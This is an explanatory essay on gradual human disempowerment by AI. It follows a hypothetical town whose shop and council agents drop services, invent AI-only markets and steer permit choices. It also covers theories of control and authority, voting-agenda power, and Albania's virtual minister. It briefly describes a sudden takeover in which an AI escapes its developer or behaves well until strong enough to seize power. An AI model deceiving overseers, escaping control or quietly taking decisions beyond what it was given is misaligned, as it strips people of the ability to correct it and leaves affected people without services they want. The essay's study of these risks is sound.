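# How AI systems could come to choose their own services and run activities without people

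## The scenario and where the idea comes from

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without any takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but the worry behind it is much older. In one form of it, people hand over decisions about services one at a time, usually for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed, until AI systems decide which services anyone can get and part of the economy runs without people.

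### A town and its agents

In a hypothetical town of twenty thousand people, the grocer, the pharmacist and the hardware shop owner have each bought an AI agent to order stock and set prices. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, accounts or machines. The grocer's agent has a profit target, a login for the wholesalers' ordering pages and a bank account with a spending limit, so it can do most of a purchasing manager's job. A delivery firm's agent plans routes and books vans. The town hall's agent checks permit applications, and after a good first year the council lets it issue simple permits without an official's signature.

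Then the town changes a little at a time. The delivery agent stops serving the farms on the north road, where parcels are few and the vans lose money. The pharmacist's agent stops ordering a brand of dressing that sells slowly. The permit agent has a target for how many days each application takes, and it approves three standard shopfront designs so much faster than any other that builders stop proposing anything else, although the council never banned other designs. The agents also add services. The grocer's agent starts a meal subscription, which does well. The delivery agent begins to sell spare van space by the quarter-hour to the shops' agents, which resell what they don't use to one another. No person in the town asked for this market or trades in it. Prices change several times a minute, but the manager of the delivery firm sees only a monthly total.

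Most residents would probably like this town. Food costs less, a permit takes two days, and each change on its own looks like one a shopkeeper might have made anyway.

The scenario has two features. The first is that AI systems choose which services exist. The agents decided that the north road would get no parcels and that the town would get a meal subscription, and the owners found out later, if at all. The second is that some activities are AI-only, which means that every participant is an AI system. The market in van space is one example. It would be AI-only whether a rule kept people out, trading was too fast or too complicated for them to follow, or the agents simply never picked a human trading partner. Either feature can occur without the other. Agents might choose every service in a town where people still staff all of them, and a council could set up an auction for parking spaces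 in which only machines bid, while watching it closely and keeping the power to end it. The worry is that both features will occur together across many towns and industries, after owners have stopped checking what their agents do.

The scenario starts from ordinary practices. Any firm with more than one employee delegates, which means giving another party a decision to make, with or without the power to take it back. Machines have also done people's work for centuries. In ordinary automation, machines do the work while people still set the goals, can change them, and can take the work back. The grocer's agent is ordinary automation as long as the grocer decides what kind of shop it is, notices when the agent departs from that, and could do the ordering by hand next week if she had to. Once that stops being true, the software is no longer ordinary automation, even if its code hasn't changed.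 The difference lies in the grocer's skills, records, contracts and competitors, so inspecting the software alone would not reveal it.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Loss of control, in the broad sense needed to describe the town, means that people can no longer steer something that matters to them or fix it when it goes wrong. Much of the literature uses the phrase more narrowly, for a failure to constrain an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, collect several such definitions and object that they concern the machine and leave out what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They also argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. That seems right for the north road, where farmers can no longer get parcels or find anyone able to restore the route. This is a loss whether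 or not we think of the route-planning program as having power over them.

An AI system with aims its developer did not intend could suddenly seize power, either after escaping from the computers on which the developer runs it or after behaving well until it is strong enough to stop. Kulveit and colleagues name this as one of the two scenarios that dominate discussion of AI risk, the other being deliberate misuse. The system acts abruptly, possibly after a period of deception, to secure a decisive strategic advantage (roughly, a lead that nobody can later contest). A particular system is responsible for the takeover, which happens at a particular time, and people have some chance of detecting the system's intentions beforehand.

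In a gradual loss, no agent in the town disobeys or conceals anything, and each does roughly what its owner bought it to do. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, says in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that the handover could happen even if researchers succeed in preventing AI systems from seeking power. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

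A small group of people using AI to take power would also be a different case. A general or a head of government might use AI agents to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. 80,000 Hours refers its readers to an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson on how a tiny group could do this. Influence would then pass from many people to a few, but people would still hold it. If the owner of the delivery firm had told the agent to cut off the north road because the farmers campaigned against him, that would be a familiar abuse of power carried out with AI, whereas in the gradual scenario nobody gave the order.

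These cases overlap. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by who or what is responsible. They class a sudden takeover as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions, and the slow handover as a systemic risk, which no single actor meant to produce. But they also list concentration of power as a systemic risk, along with mass unemployment, and they expect most real cases to have several causes. 80,000 Hours also finds it hard to separate gradual disempowerment from the risk of power-seeking AI. A town that has already handed its deliveries and permits to AI agents would presumably be easier for a faction or a misbehaving system to take over.

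People also disagree about how bad a gradual loss would be. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for a long time. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but lists several reasons it might be less pressing. For example, advanced AI might help people solve it along the way, or a future in which humanity has lost its power might turn out nearly as good as the alternatives.

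### The history of the idea

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler claimed that people were becoming more subservient to machines day by day, and that if they found it impossible to give machines up, their servitude had already begun. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in a passage where people accept any arrangement that brings them cheaper food and clothing, and "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant as satire. He did acknowledge a serious objection to his thesis in the letter, since machines depended on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

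Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in organisms and machines, knew Butler's prediction and proposed a way it could come about. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, which makes human criticism too late to be useful. His example was a factory set to make as many bottles as possible. The owner could go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

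The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this idea to an extreme in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary of the passage in *Superintelligence 18*, artificial minds might not be conscious if consciousness did not help them earn wages, and if such minds replaced people, the Earth might have an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit". Bostrom's concern is whether anyone is left to experience anything, which is a separate matter from who decides, since a town can have AI-only markets and still have plenty of contented residents.

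Scott Alexander's blog essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) is closer to the market in van space. It imagines a battery maker that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots, and is then bought by a fund run by an algorithm. Eventually, companies like this sell only to one another. Alexander himself doubted this scenario. He reasoned that companies are created ultimately to meet human demand, so a closed loop without people would have to form by accident. He also expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around lesser systems.

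Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" followed in 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano for the claim that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. In 2021 Andrew Critch wrote about multipolar failure, which is failure in a world with many AI systems and no dominant one. He presented a scenario called the Production Web, which Grey and Segerie include in their appendix of forecasts. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state. Nearly everyone in this line of work argues from analogy, thought experiments or incentives, and none had a real town to study.

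### Agents in late 2026

By late 2026, some of the technology such a town would need was on sale. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an almost daily flow of new digital assistants, from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, for managing a person's work and life. It lists coding, hard science and frontier mathematics among the fields in which AI increasingly excels. It describes robots that beat people at packing boxes or building houses as something that could still come. By that account, the town's agents that order stock, set prices and process permits are closer to existing products than the machines that would load its vans. However, the article gives no test results, and a list of skills is weaker evidence than a record of agents running a business for a year.

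In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that people in the wider economy had delegated only a small amount of economic choice to algorithms, mainly in product recommendation, trading and logistics. Consumer spending made up around 70% of United States output, and payments for labour around 60%. (The two figures overlap because the first measures how output is used and the second measures who is paid for producing it.) Kulveit and colleagues took these figures as signs of an economy in which people mostly make things for other people.

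The concern has reached general readers. CBS News illustrates it with the owner of a hammer manufacturer who does not want to dismiss the staff but does so once a competitor brings in cheaper robots. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that most people still imagine rogue AI breaking into data centres, and have not considered that AI could take over by continuing its assigned job of automating everything. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, worried that people will lose skills they no longer practise, leaving no one able to make repairs when something breaks.

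The town example leaves three questions open. How would people come to hand decisions to agents when any owner could refuse? What would turn a convenient arrangement into one that nobody could stop? What evidence would show that a real town or industry was on this path, rather than just buying better machines?

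## What it means for an AI system to decide

The delivery agent in the town dropped the north road, and it seems natural to say that the agent decided to. The firm's manager might say the decision was hers, because she bought the agent, wrote its profit target, and could put the farms back on the route this afternoon. Both descriptions are partly right, and a lot of the argument about gradual disempowerment depends on the difference between them.

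An AI system doesn't need to be conscious to decide something in the sense used here. Chin and colleagues describe an AI system as having goals whenever its behaviour is goal-directed enough, much as people say that a company wants profit. Similarly, an AI system decides a matter if its choice among the options settles what happens. It is often hard to say whether the system's choice settles the matter, because in nearly every real case a person has the right to object.

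### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising. They also exclude luck, so a lottery winner didn't control becoming rich, because she couldn't have done it reliably. They call whoever has the goal the entity, and the means of reaching it the system. An entity can be one farmer, a company or a whole research community, and a system can be a heater, a fleet of lorries or a government department.

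They set four conditions for being in control. First, the entity must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail or stop being worth having. Second, it needs a working control loop, in which it senses the relevant part of the world, decides, acts, and then senses what the action did.

The third condition is that the system has enough capacity to respond to disturbances. Chin and colleagues take this from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a system needs enough different responses to counter whatever might push it off course. A boiler too small for a blizzard fails this condition, as does a powerful boiler that someone has capped to save fuel, or a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. The fourth condition is that if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals align well enough with the goal of the whole. For example,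 a delivery driver can be indifferent to the company's plans for growth, as long as he wants the parcels to arrive.

On the north road, different people lack different conditions for control. The manager sees only a monthly total, so her control loop gets no information about the farms. A farmer there knows that the parcels have stopped and can set the goal of getting them back, but he has no means of acting on it. Chin and colleagues insist for this reason that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In their notation, *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if an entity with goal *g* has a system *s* that can reliably reach it. Several systems used to give "yes" for the farmer's goal of having parcels delivered to his gate, but now none does. The answer for the firm's goal of profit was "yes" throughout.

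Chin and colleagues argue that control doesn't require command. They are replying to theorists who doubt that anyone controls a society, and in particular to the view that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. A delivery company, for example, doesn't drive the vans itself, but it sets routes, rules and bonuses, and it controls deliveries if the parcels reliably arrive.

Under the narrower definitions, which look only at whether people can constrain the AI system, nobody in the town has lost control of anything. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model will obey needs a definition like this. But if what matters is human welfare, a narrow definition can also be too sensitive. It would count a shop as having lost control if it couldn't restrain a chatbot for an afternoon, even if everything its customers care about carried on.

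The broader definition also covers losses from disruption alone, and the four conditions show how these happen. AI can add disturbances. Fake evidence takes much less effort to generate than to check, so enough of it could leave a court unable to do its job, even if no machine had acquired the court's powers. An organisation can also give up capacity it still needs. Chin and colleagues use the payments company Klarna as an example. Its AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in the first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, service got worse for unusual cases, and the company started recruiting people again.

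This definition is so broad that it can't by itself pick out the losses of control worth worrying about. Chin and colleagues accept that even someone who misses a train has lost some control. A harder problem is that people adjust their goals to what they can achieve. If the farmer gives up on deliveries and decides to drive into town every Friday, he has an attainable goal that he reliably achieves, so by the definition he is back in control. Chin and colleagues could answer that he is still not in control of his original goal, but that answer works only as long as he remembers having had it.

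Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, build their argument on this weakness. They claim that an AI system could follow human intentions faithfully, seek no power, and still reduce what people are able to do, because it helps form the intentions it follows. They describe an AI system that repeatedly helps someone choose an action. The person stops considering a few of the options, and after many repetitions their choices cluster around one. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed the goals of simulated people even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated worlds were very simple, so the results are evidence that the mechanism is coherent but provide little evidence of how strongly it operates on real people.

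### Four levels of decision

An agent can decide at four levels: carrying out a task, choosing the means to a goal, choosing among goals, and changing the goals. The grocer's agent works at the first level if it sends the order she wrote, and at the second if it picks the wholesaler and the quantities itself. Suppose she has told it to make a profit and never to run out of milk. If it can't do both, it has to choose between those goals, which is the third level. It would reach the fourth if it replaced profit with another goal, such as market share.

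Most AI agents work at the first two levels. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton observe that people mostly still supply the end goals, while the system forms sub-goals and plans. The passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, and the service would be useless if she had to specify every turn. Chai and Railton don't think this limit is permanent, since humans and other natural agents revise their end goals too. They also resist ranking agents on one scale. They list seven capacities, such as representing the surroundings, planning, learning and acting without outside control, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of another. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has somewhat more.

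People can lose important decisions even if they keep the end goals, because the level of a decision depends on whose goals one has in mind. Chin and colleagues point out that hiring a driver is a routine operational matter for the company, while taking the job may be a strategic choice for the driver. Similarly, the north road route was a means to profit for the firm, so an agent with authority only over means was entitled to drop it. But that decision may determine whether a farmer who sells cheese by post has a business. Most services in a market economy are means to somebody's profit, so an agent that never rises above the second level can still determine which services other people get.

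Vague instructions also leave an AI system to choose between competing goals. If the council tells its permit agent to run the office well but hasn't weighed speed against the variety of buildings, the agent will have to do so. A numerical target makes the instruction precise, but whoever wrote the target has then made the trade-off, perhaps without noticing.

The highest levels are also the hardest to check. Chin and colleagues note that a strategic decision is difficult to prove wrong, both at the time and for long afterwards. The grocer will know within days if her agent orders ten times too much lettuce. But if an AI adviser persuades her to turn the shop into a warehouse, she may not find out for years whether that was a mistake, and by then she may be in the habit of deferring to the adviser.

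### Formal and real authority

The manager of the delivery firm never gave up her right to set routes. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call a recognised right to make a decision, like hers, formal authority. They distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Their model shows how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, even when everybody follows the rules.

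A boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than guess. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, each depending on that person's effort. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it as long as their interests are close enough that it is better for her than doing nothing. The boss holds formal authority throughout, but the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

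As an example with invented numbers, suppose a council clerk has the right to overrule the permit agent. She used to read every application, and the rules have not changed, but she now studies only one in ten closely enough to form her own view, so *E* is 0.1. The agent reaches a usable assessment nine times in ten, so *e* is 0.9. The agent's choice then prevails in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and the clerk's in 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens.

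The clerk may have good reason to check less. Suppose the best outcome is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite gives her that outcome with probability *α*. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*αeB*. Raising *E* a little therefore gains her (1 − *αe*)*B* per unit, because the agent would sometimes have given her what she wanted anyway. With *e* at 0.9, that gain is 0.55*B* if *α* is 0.5, but only 0.145*B* if *α* is 0.95. The better informed the agent is, and the closer its choices are to hers, the less she gains from checking, so she checks less and the agent's real authority grows. An AI agent that is good at its job could therefore come to settle most of what an office does.

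Aghion and Tirole treated this as a trade-off rather than a malfunction. A subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but the boss loses some control. They also found that a subordinate gains real authority when the boss is overloaded or decisions are urgent, and a clerk supervising software that processes applications in seconds faces both conditions.

The model fits AI agents imperfectly. A human subordinate works harder if he expects to get his way, which is one reason to give him discretion, but software presumably needs no such encouragement. The boss in the model also knows how far her subordinate's interests match her own. The clerk may have only a rough idea of this match, *α*, and an overnight update to the agent could change it. The model also includes only two parties, so it leaves out the farmers on the north road.

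### Who can settle a vote

Groups make many decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats these decisions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach a collective choice. The basic concept is a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could no longer settle the choice after losing any one of its members.

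Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking human agency by how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI could erode that agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold deciding roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so join decisive coalitions. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose. The formal end state of this process is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

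An invented example, not one from the report, shows how the metrics work. A committee of five people licenses a town's shops by majority vote. Any three members can settle a vote and no two can, so the minimal decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. The council then starts replacing members with AI systems.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
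|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems voting independently | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Three people, two copies of one model that always vote alike | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems voting independently | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Two people, three copies of one model that always vote alike | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two independent AI members there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but their composition has changed a great deal. People can now win without an AI vote only if all three of them agree.

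The last two rows have the same number of AI seats but very different consequences. If the three AI systems vote independently, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include at least one person. If they are copies that always agree, they form a bloc with three of the five votes, and that bloc is the only minimal coalition. The two people can still attend meetings and speak, but they cannot affect any result, which is the end state for this committee.

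Real AI systems would probably fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Two agents built on the same model can have different instructions and see different documents, but their errors may well be related. The market is also concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in late 2025.

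Disenfranchisement looks different in the metrics. If the council cut the committee from five people to three, there would be three minimal coalitions, each made up of two people. All the coalitions would still be human, but a decision would need only two people instead of three.

A single minimal coalition is an end state because, under the existing rules, outsiders have no influence left to lose. Any decisive coalition can be reduced to a minimal one by removing members whose agreement isn't needed. If only one minimal coalition exists, every decisive coalition must therefore contain it. Nothing can pass without the agreement of all its members, and nobody else's agreement matters.

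But this formal condition doesn't mention AI. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous also has exactly one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and an absolute monarch is a minimal coalition of one, so an observer would have to check who is in the coalition before being alarmed. The requirement that one coalition be decisive for *all* choices is also very demanding. Different AI systems could dominate licensing, lending and deliveries, each in its own committee. People might then have little say anywhere even though the formal end state had not been reached, so monitoring for that state could reveal the problem too late.

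The count also depends on what one takes the rules to be. The delivery firm's written rules make the manager a decisive coalition by herself, but in practice the agent's choice stands on every route she doesn't look at. An auditor who read only the rulebook would record her formal authority and conclude that nothing had changed.

### Choosing what people choose from

A person or system can control the agenda without having a vote. The standard demonstration uses a cycle of preferences, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three councillors must choose what to do with an empty plot.

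- Ana prefers a park to a market, and a market to a car park.
- Ben prefers a market to a car park, and a car park to a park.
- Cleo prefers a car park to a park, and a park to a market.

Suppose three people are choosing between a park, a market and a car park. By two votes to one, the park beats the market, the market beats the car park, and the car park beats the park. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. Now suppose an AI system schedules the votes, with two options in the first round and the winner facing the third. If the park faces the market first, the park wins and then loses to the car park. If the market faces the car park first, the market wins and then loses to the park. The option held back for the second round always wins, so the AI system can choose the result by setting the order, even though only people vote and every vote is free and fair.

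The order still determines the result even if the councillors see this coming and vote tactically. When the car park comes last, they can work out that if the park wins the first vote, the car park will win the second. The first vote is therefore really between the market and the car park, and the market wins. A scheduler that accounts for tactical voting only has to use a different order.

Cycles may be uncommon, though, and without one the order of votes matters much less. If one option would beat each of the others head to head, it wins in any order as long as people vote sincerely. Leaving an option out is more powerful because it works without a cycle. Suppose all three councillors would choose the park, but the system that prepares their papers lists only the market and the car park because its cost estimate for parks is too high. They will hold a proper vote and get something none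 of them wanted most. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms and practically invisible, since people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had excluded.

Someone counting coalitions on the existing ballot would miss this loss too. Any two of the three councillors, all of them human, can still choose between the market and the car park. The loss appears only when the count includes options that could have been on the ballot, because no two councillors can bring about the park.

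How much power this gives an AI system depends on how hard it is to put an option back. If any councillor can add an option to the ballot, and knows enough to want to, leaving it out does little harm. With the town's permit agent, adding an option is possible but slow. Builders can still submit an unusual shopfront, but the delay discourages them, and after a few years the council may be choosing among three designs even though it never decided to limit the choice.

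### Thermostats, autopilots, index funds and rubber stamps

A thermostat has a complete control loop. It senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on without anyone's approval. Few people would worry about having handed power to it because, as Chin and colleagues explain, it doesn't set its own goals, and somebody outside the system chose the temperature. The thermostat works at the first level of decision, and the person in the room will notice within the hour if it goes wrong.

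An aircraft's autopilot looks mostly like ordinary automation. It can hold a course and follow a programmed route, but the crew chose the destination and can disconnect it. If something happens too fast for the pilot to understand, though, the automatic system has real authority for those seconds, regardless of who is formally in command. Chai and Railton make the same point about driverless cars, which must sometimes avoid an accident with no time to consult anyone. People accept this because the authority is narrow and brief, and everyone involved badly wants the same outcome.

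People can give up a choice without giving it to an AI system. Investors in an index fund, for example, no longer choose which companies to invest in. The software that places the fund's orders doesn't choose either, because it buys whatever shares the index contains, in the index's proportions. The people who write the rules for what belongs in the index make the choice. If they handed that work to an AI system, the investors' money would begin to follow an AI's decisions, even though neither the fund nor its trading software had changed.

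The official who approves everything is a harder case. A high approval rate proves little, since a careful official with an excellent assistant would also approve nearly everything. The question is whether she would have refused a bad proposal. Chin and colleagues describe a case from South Korea which suggests that several people can approve something with very little scrutiny. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, someone had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and none raised the historical association.

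A person asked an AI system for the slogan and a person used it, so the system did not decide on it alone. The slogan was reportedly added after the campaign was approved and never submitted for separate approval, so even a careful approver might have missed it. The seven approvers had formal authority over the campaign, but real authority over the slogan lay with whoever added it and the AI tool that supplied the wording.

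### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has the opposite arrangement, an AI system with a grand title. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a virtual assistant named Diella would join his cabinet. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, calls Diella the minister for public procurement, whose job is to assess each bid for a public contract independently and objectively. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, gives the title as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, in charge of overseeing procurement. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

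Diella began as an assistant that the government created with Microsoft earlier that year for e-Albania, the online portal for public services, according to Semini (2025), reporting for the Associated Press. It had helped people there with about a million enquiries and documents. The portal was already central to public life, and Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, puts the share of digital services at 95%. Diella told parliament that it was there to help people, not replace them, and had no personal ambition or interests.

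Assessing a bid could mean anything from the first level of decision to the third. If officials write the criteria and Diella adds up the scores, it is only doing arithmetic. If it weighs price against quality by its own judgment and nobody reopens the result, it has real authority over public money. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* called the extent of human oversight unclear and warned that the system remained open to bias and manipulation. Chin and colleagues describe Diella as having taken over decisions "at least on paper", which seems about right. Diella's title shows its formal authority, or at least the publicity around it. To assess its real authority, one would need to know who wrote the scoring rules, whether an official can overturn a score, and how often one does.

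In February 2026, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha was suing Albania's government because, she said, she had never agreed to let it use her face and voice for its virtual minister. As the defendant, the government still has to answer for what it does with the minister.

A less theatrical part of the plan, an AI assistant for each of 83 members of parliament, may matter more. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that the government expected the assistants to be working by the end of 2026. They are to transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed, suggest responses in debates and supply knowledge of EU law. If all 83 run on the same model, they may leave the same things out of their briefings, and members who read only the briefings would not know what was missing. This would amount to agenda control over the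 legislature, even though the assistants would have no vote.

### The objection that a revocable decision has not been given away

The manager of the delivery firm would answer that she still decides. She lent the agent a decision and can take it back whenever she likes, just as a person who lends out her car still owns it. On this view, she now decides at a higher level, by choosing each day to keep the agent.

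She is right in many cases. In all organisations, people have to leave some decisions to others. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to control the flock without steering each sheep. They also discuss the idea of a "control paradox", in which someone has to give up control over details to gain control over the whole. If the manager would notice a bad route and could judge and replace it, the agent is ordinary automation, however many routes it plans.

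The value of a right to revoke, though, depends on how likely its holder is to use it when she has reason to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent makes 1,000 routing decisions a month, and that the manager would reverse ten of them if she knew the facts. She has the right to reverse any of the 1,000, but she checks only twenty a month, chosen at random, and the agent's choice stands in the other 980. On average, she will find one decision she would reverse every five months.

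She could switch the agent off, but she would lose 990 decisions she likes to get rid of ten she doesn't. Unless those ten are disastrous, she'll sensibly leave it running. The agent therefore gets to decide any matter that isn't serious enough to justify switching it off. If its mistakes all fall on the same few farms, though, they aren't small for the people who run those farms.

The manager can fairly reply that not using a power is different from not having it. She could start checking 200 routes a month tomorrow, and nothing in the agent would stop her. That difference is real as long as she still understands the routes and has some other way to run the vans, which is why Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. But the right to revoke the agent's authority belongs to her. The farmers on the north road have no such right, because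 they never held that authority themselves.

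## Choosing which services are provided

For years, the farmers on the north road got parcels because they paid for them, drivers were willing to make the trip, and the delivery firm's owner thought the route was worth a van. The farmers never had any authority over the firm, but in those years they didn't need it. People have influenced most services in this indirect way.

### Who decides today

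Buyers probably have the most influence. If enough people want coffee, somebody will sell it. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a coffee drinker can rely on farmers, shippers and baristas she has never met, most of whom are acting in their own interest. Workers also have influence, because a business they refuse to work for has to raise wages or close. Owners and lenders decide which ventures get money before there are any customers. The state can ban a service, subsidise it, or provide it when nobody else will.

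People sometimes use these powers on purpose, for example by boycotting a company, going on strike or turning down a job in an industry they disapprove of. Kulveit and colleagues think people have far more influence without intending to, just by shopping and working. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. An industry that harms people may have trouble finding workers today, but it wouldn't if competent AI could do the work.

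Kulveit and colleagues cite consumer spending as about 70% of United States output and labour's share as about 60%. These figures come from data published by 2024, before anyone had put an AI agent in charge of a real shop. They add that the labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Both figures are better evidence of whom the economy pays and depends on than of who chooses what it provides, which neither measures directly. If households let AI agents do all their shopping, consumer spending could stay at 70% even though people no longer picked the goods. If robots replaced the packers in a warehouse, the labour share would fall even if the owner still chose everything on the shelves. The two shares are connected because most people spend what they earn. A falling labour share would therefore leave households with less to spend unless governments redistributed income or people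 owned more of the machines.

### From filling an order to refusing one

An AI system has the least influence over which services exist when it only fills orders. For example, a customer asks for two litres of milk, and the system finds the milk, charges her and books a delivery. This is ordinary automation because the customer chose the service.

A system that predicts demand and picks the stock has a little more influence. FamilyMart, a Japanese convenience store chain, plans to install robots that refill its drinks shelves from January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Japan's FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots*, AI will use sales trends to calculate how many bottles each shelf needs. This is also ordinary automation, since the staff will see if a shelf is empty and already know how to fill it by hand. An agent that also chose which drinks to sell would have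 more discretion, but a shopkeeper who reads its list and can remove items would still be in charge.

The case is harder when the system designs a new service to meet an owner's profit target, as the grocer's agent did with its meal subscription. Shops have always had employees who think up new products, so this can also be ordinary automation, provided the grocer learns about the subscription, can judge whether it suits her shop, and can end it without wrecking the business. But many different shops could meet the same profit target, so if she still decides only the target, the agent is choosing what kind of shop she owns.

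A system could also serve mainly other AI systems, like the agents that trade van space. Whether that counts as ordinary automation depends on how quickly the effects reach someone who can respond to them. A person whose parcel arrives late will complain, but if the van space passed through ten agents first, nobody may know which agent to complain about.

Finally, the system could drop or refuse a service that people want. Human shopkeepers also drop products, and an owner who reviews the figures and approves the cut has made the decision herself. But a missing service leaves little evidence. Once the pharmacist's agent stops ordering a dressing, the sales records show no demand for it, because nobody can buy it. They also leave out customers who look for it on the shelf and go away. The pharmacist can't correct a loss she never hears about, so an agent can go beyond ordinary automation here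 without anyone noticing.

### Buying more with a shrinking share

People could lose influence over services even while they buy more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people initially account for 95 of every 100 units of demand and AI-run firms for the other 5, and that human demand grows 2% a year while demand from AI-run firms grows 30%. The two are equal after *t* years when 95 × 1.02^*t* = 5 × 1.30^*t*, which gives *t* = ln 19 / ln(1.30/1.02), or about 12 years.

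| Year | Human demand | Demand from AI-run firms | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 105 | 19 | 85% |
| 10 | 116 | 69 | 63% |
| About 12 | 121 | 121 | 50% |
| 20 | 141 | 950 | 13% |

When the two are equal, people are buying about 27% more than at the start, but their share of demand has fallen from 95% to 50%. This is relative disempowerment. In the version Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might live comfortably on investments or a basic income while a growing share of economic activity went into things they did not ask for or understand.

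The timing depends heavily on the 30% growth rate. If demand from AI-run firms grew 10% a year instead, it would take about 39 years to catch up. The starting size matters less, since starting at 1 unit instead of 5 would delay the crossover by only about seven years. Growth of 30% a year can't continue forever, and demand from AI-run firms might level off long before it reached half of the total.

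The example also assumes that what AI-run firms buy doesn't end up serving people. If an AI-run bakery buys flour to make bread for the town, the flour isn't separate demand, because the people who buy the bread are already counted in the 95. National accounts leave out such purchases for the same reason. The 5 units would have to be things like computers and power that AI-run firms buy to expand or to serve one another, with little benefit ever reaching people. Scott Alexander doubted that a closed loop like this would arise except by accident, and if he is right, the human share may hardly fall.

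Even if people's share of total spending falls, they may not be worse off. A baker whose customers used to spend 95 and now spend 121 still has good reason to keep baking, whoever else is buying. The share matters much more when supply is fixed. Suppose people and AI-run firms each spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, and nobody can make more land. By the crossover, total spending has grown by 142%, so the price of land has also risen by 142%. People's budgets have grown by only 27%, so they can afford 1.27/2.42, or about 53%, of the land they could before. By year 20 they can afford about 14%.

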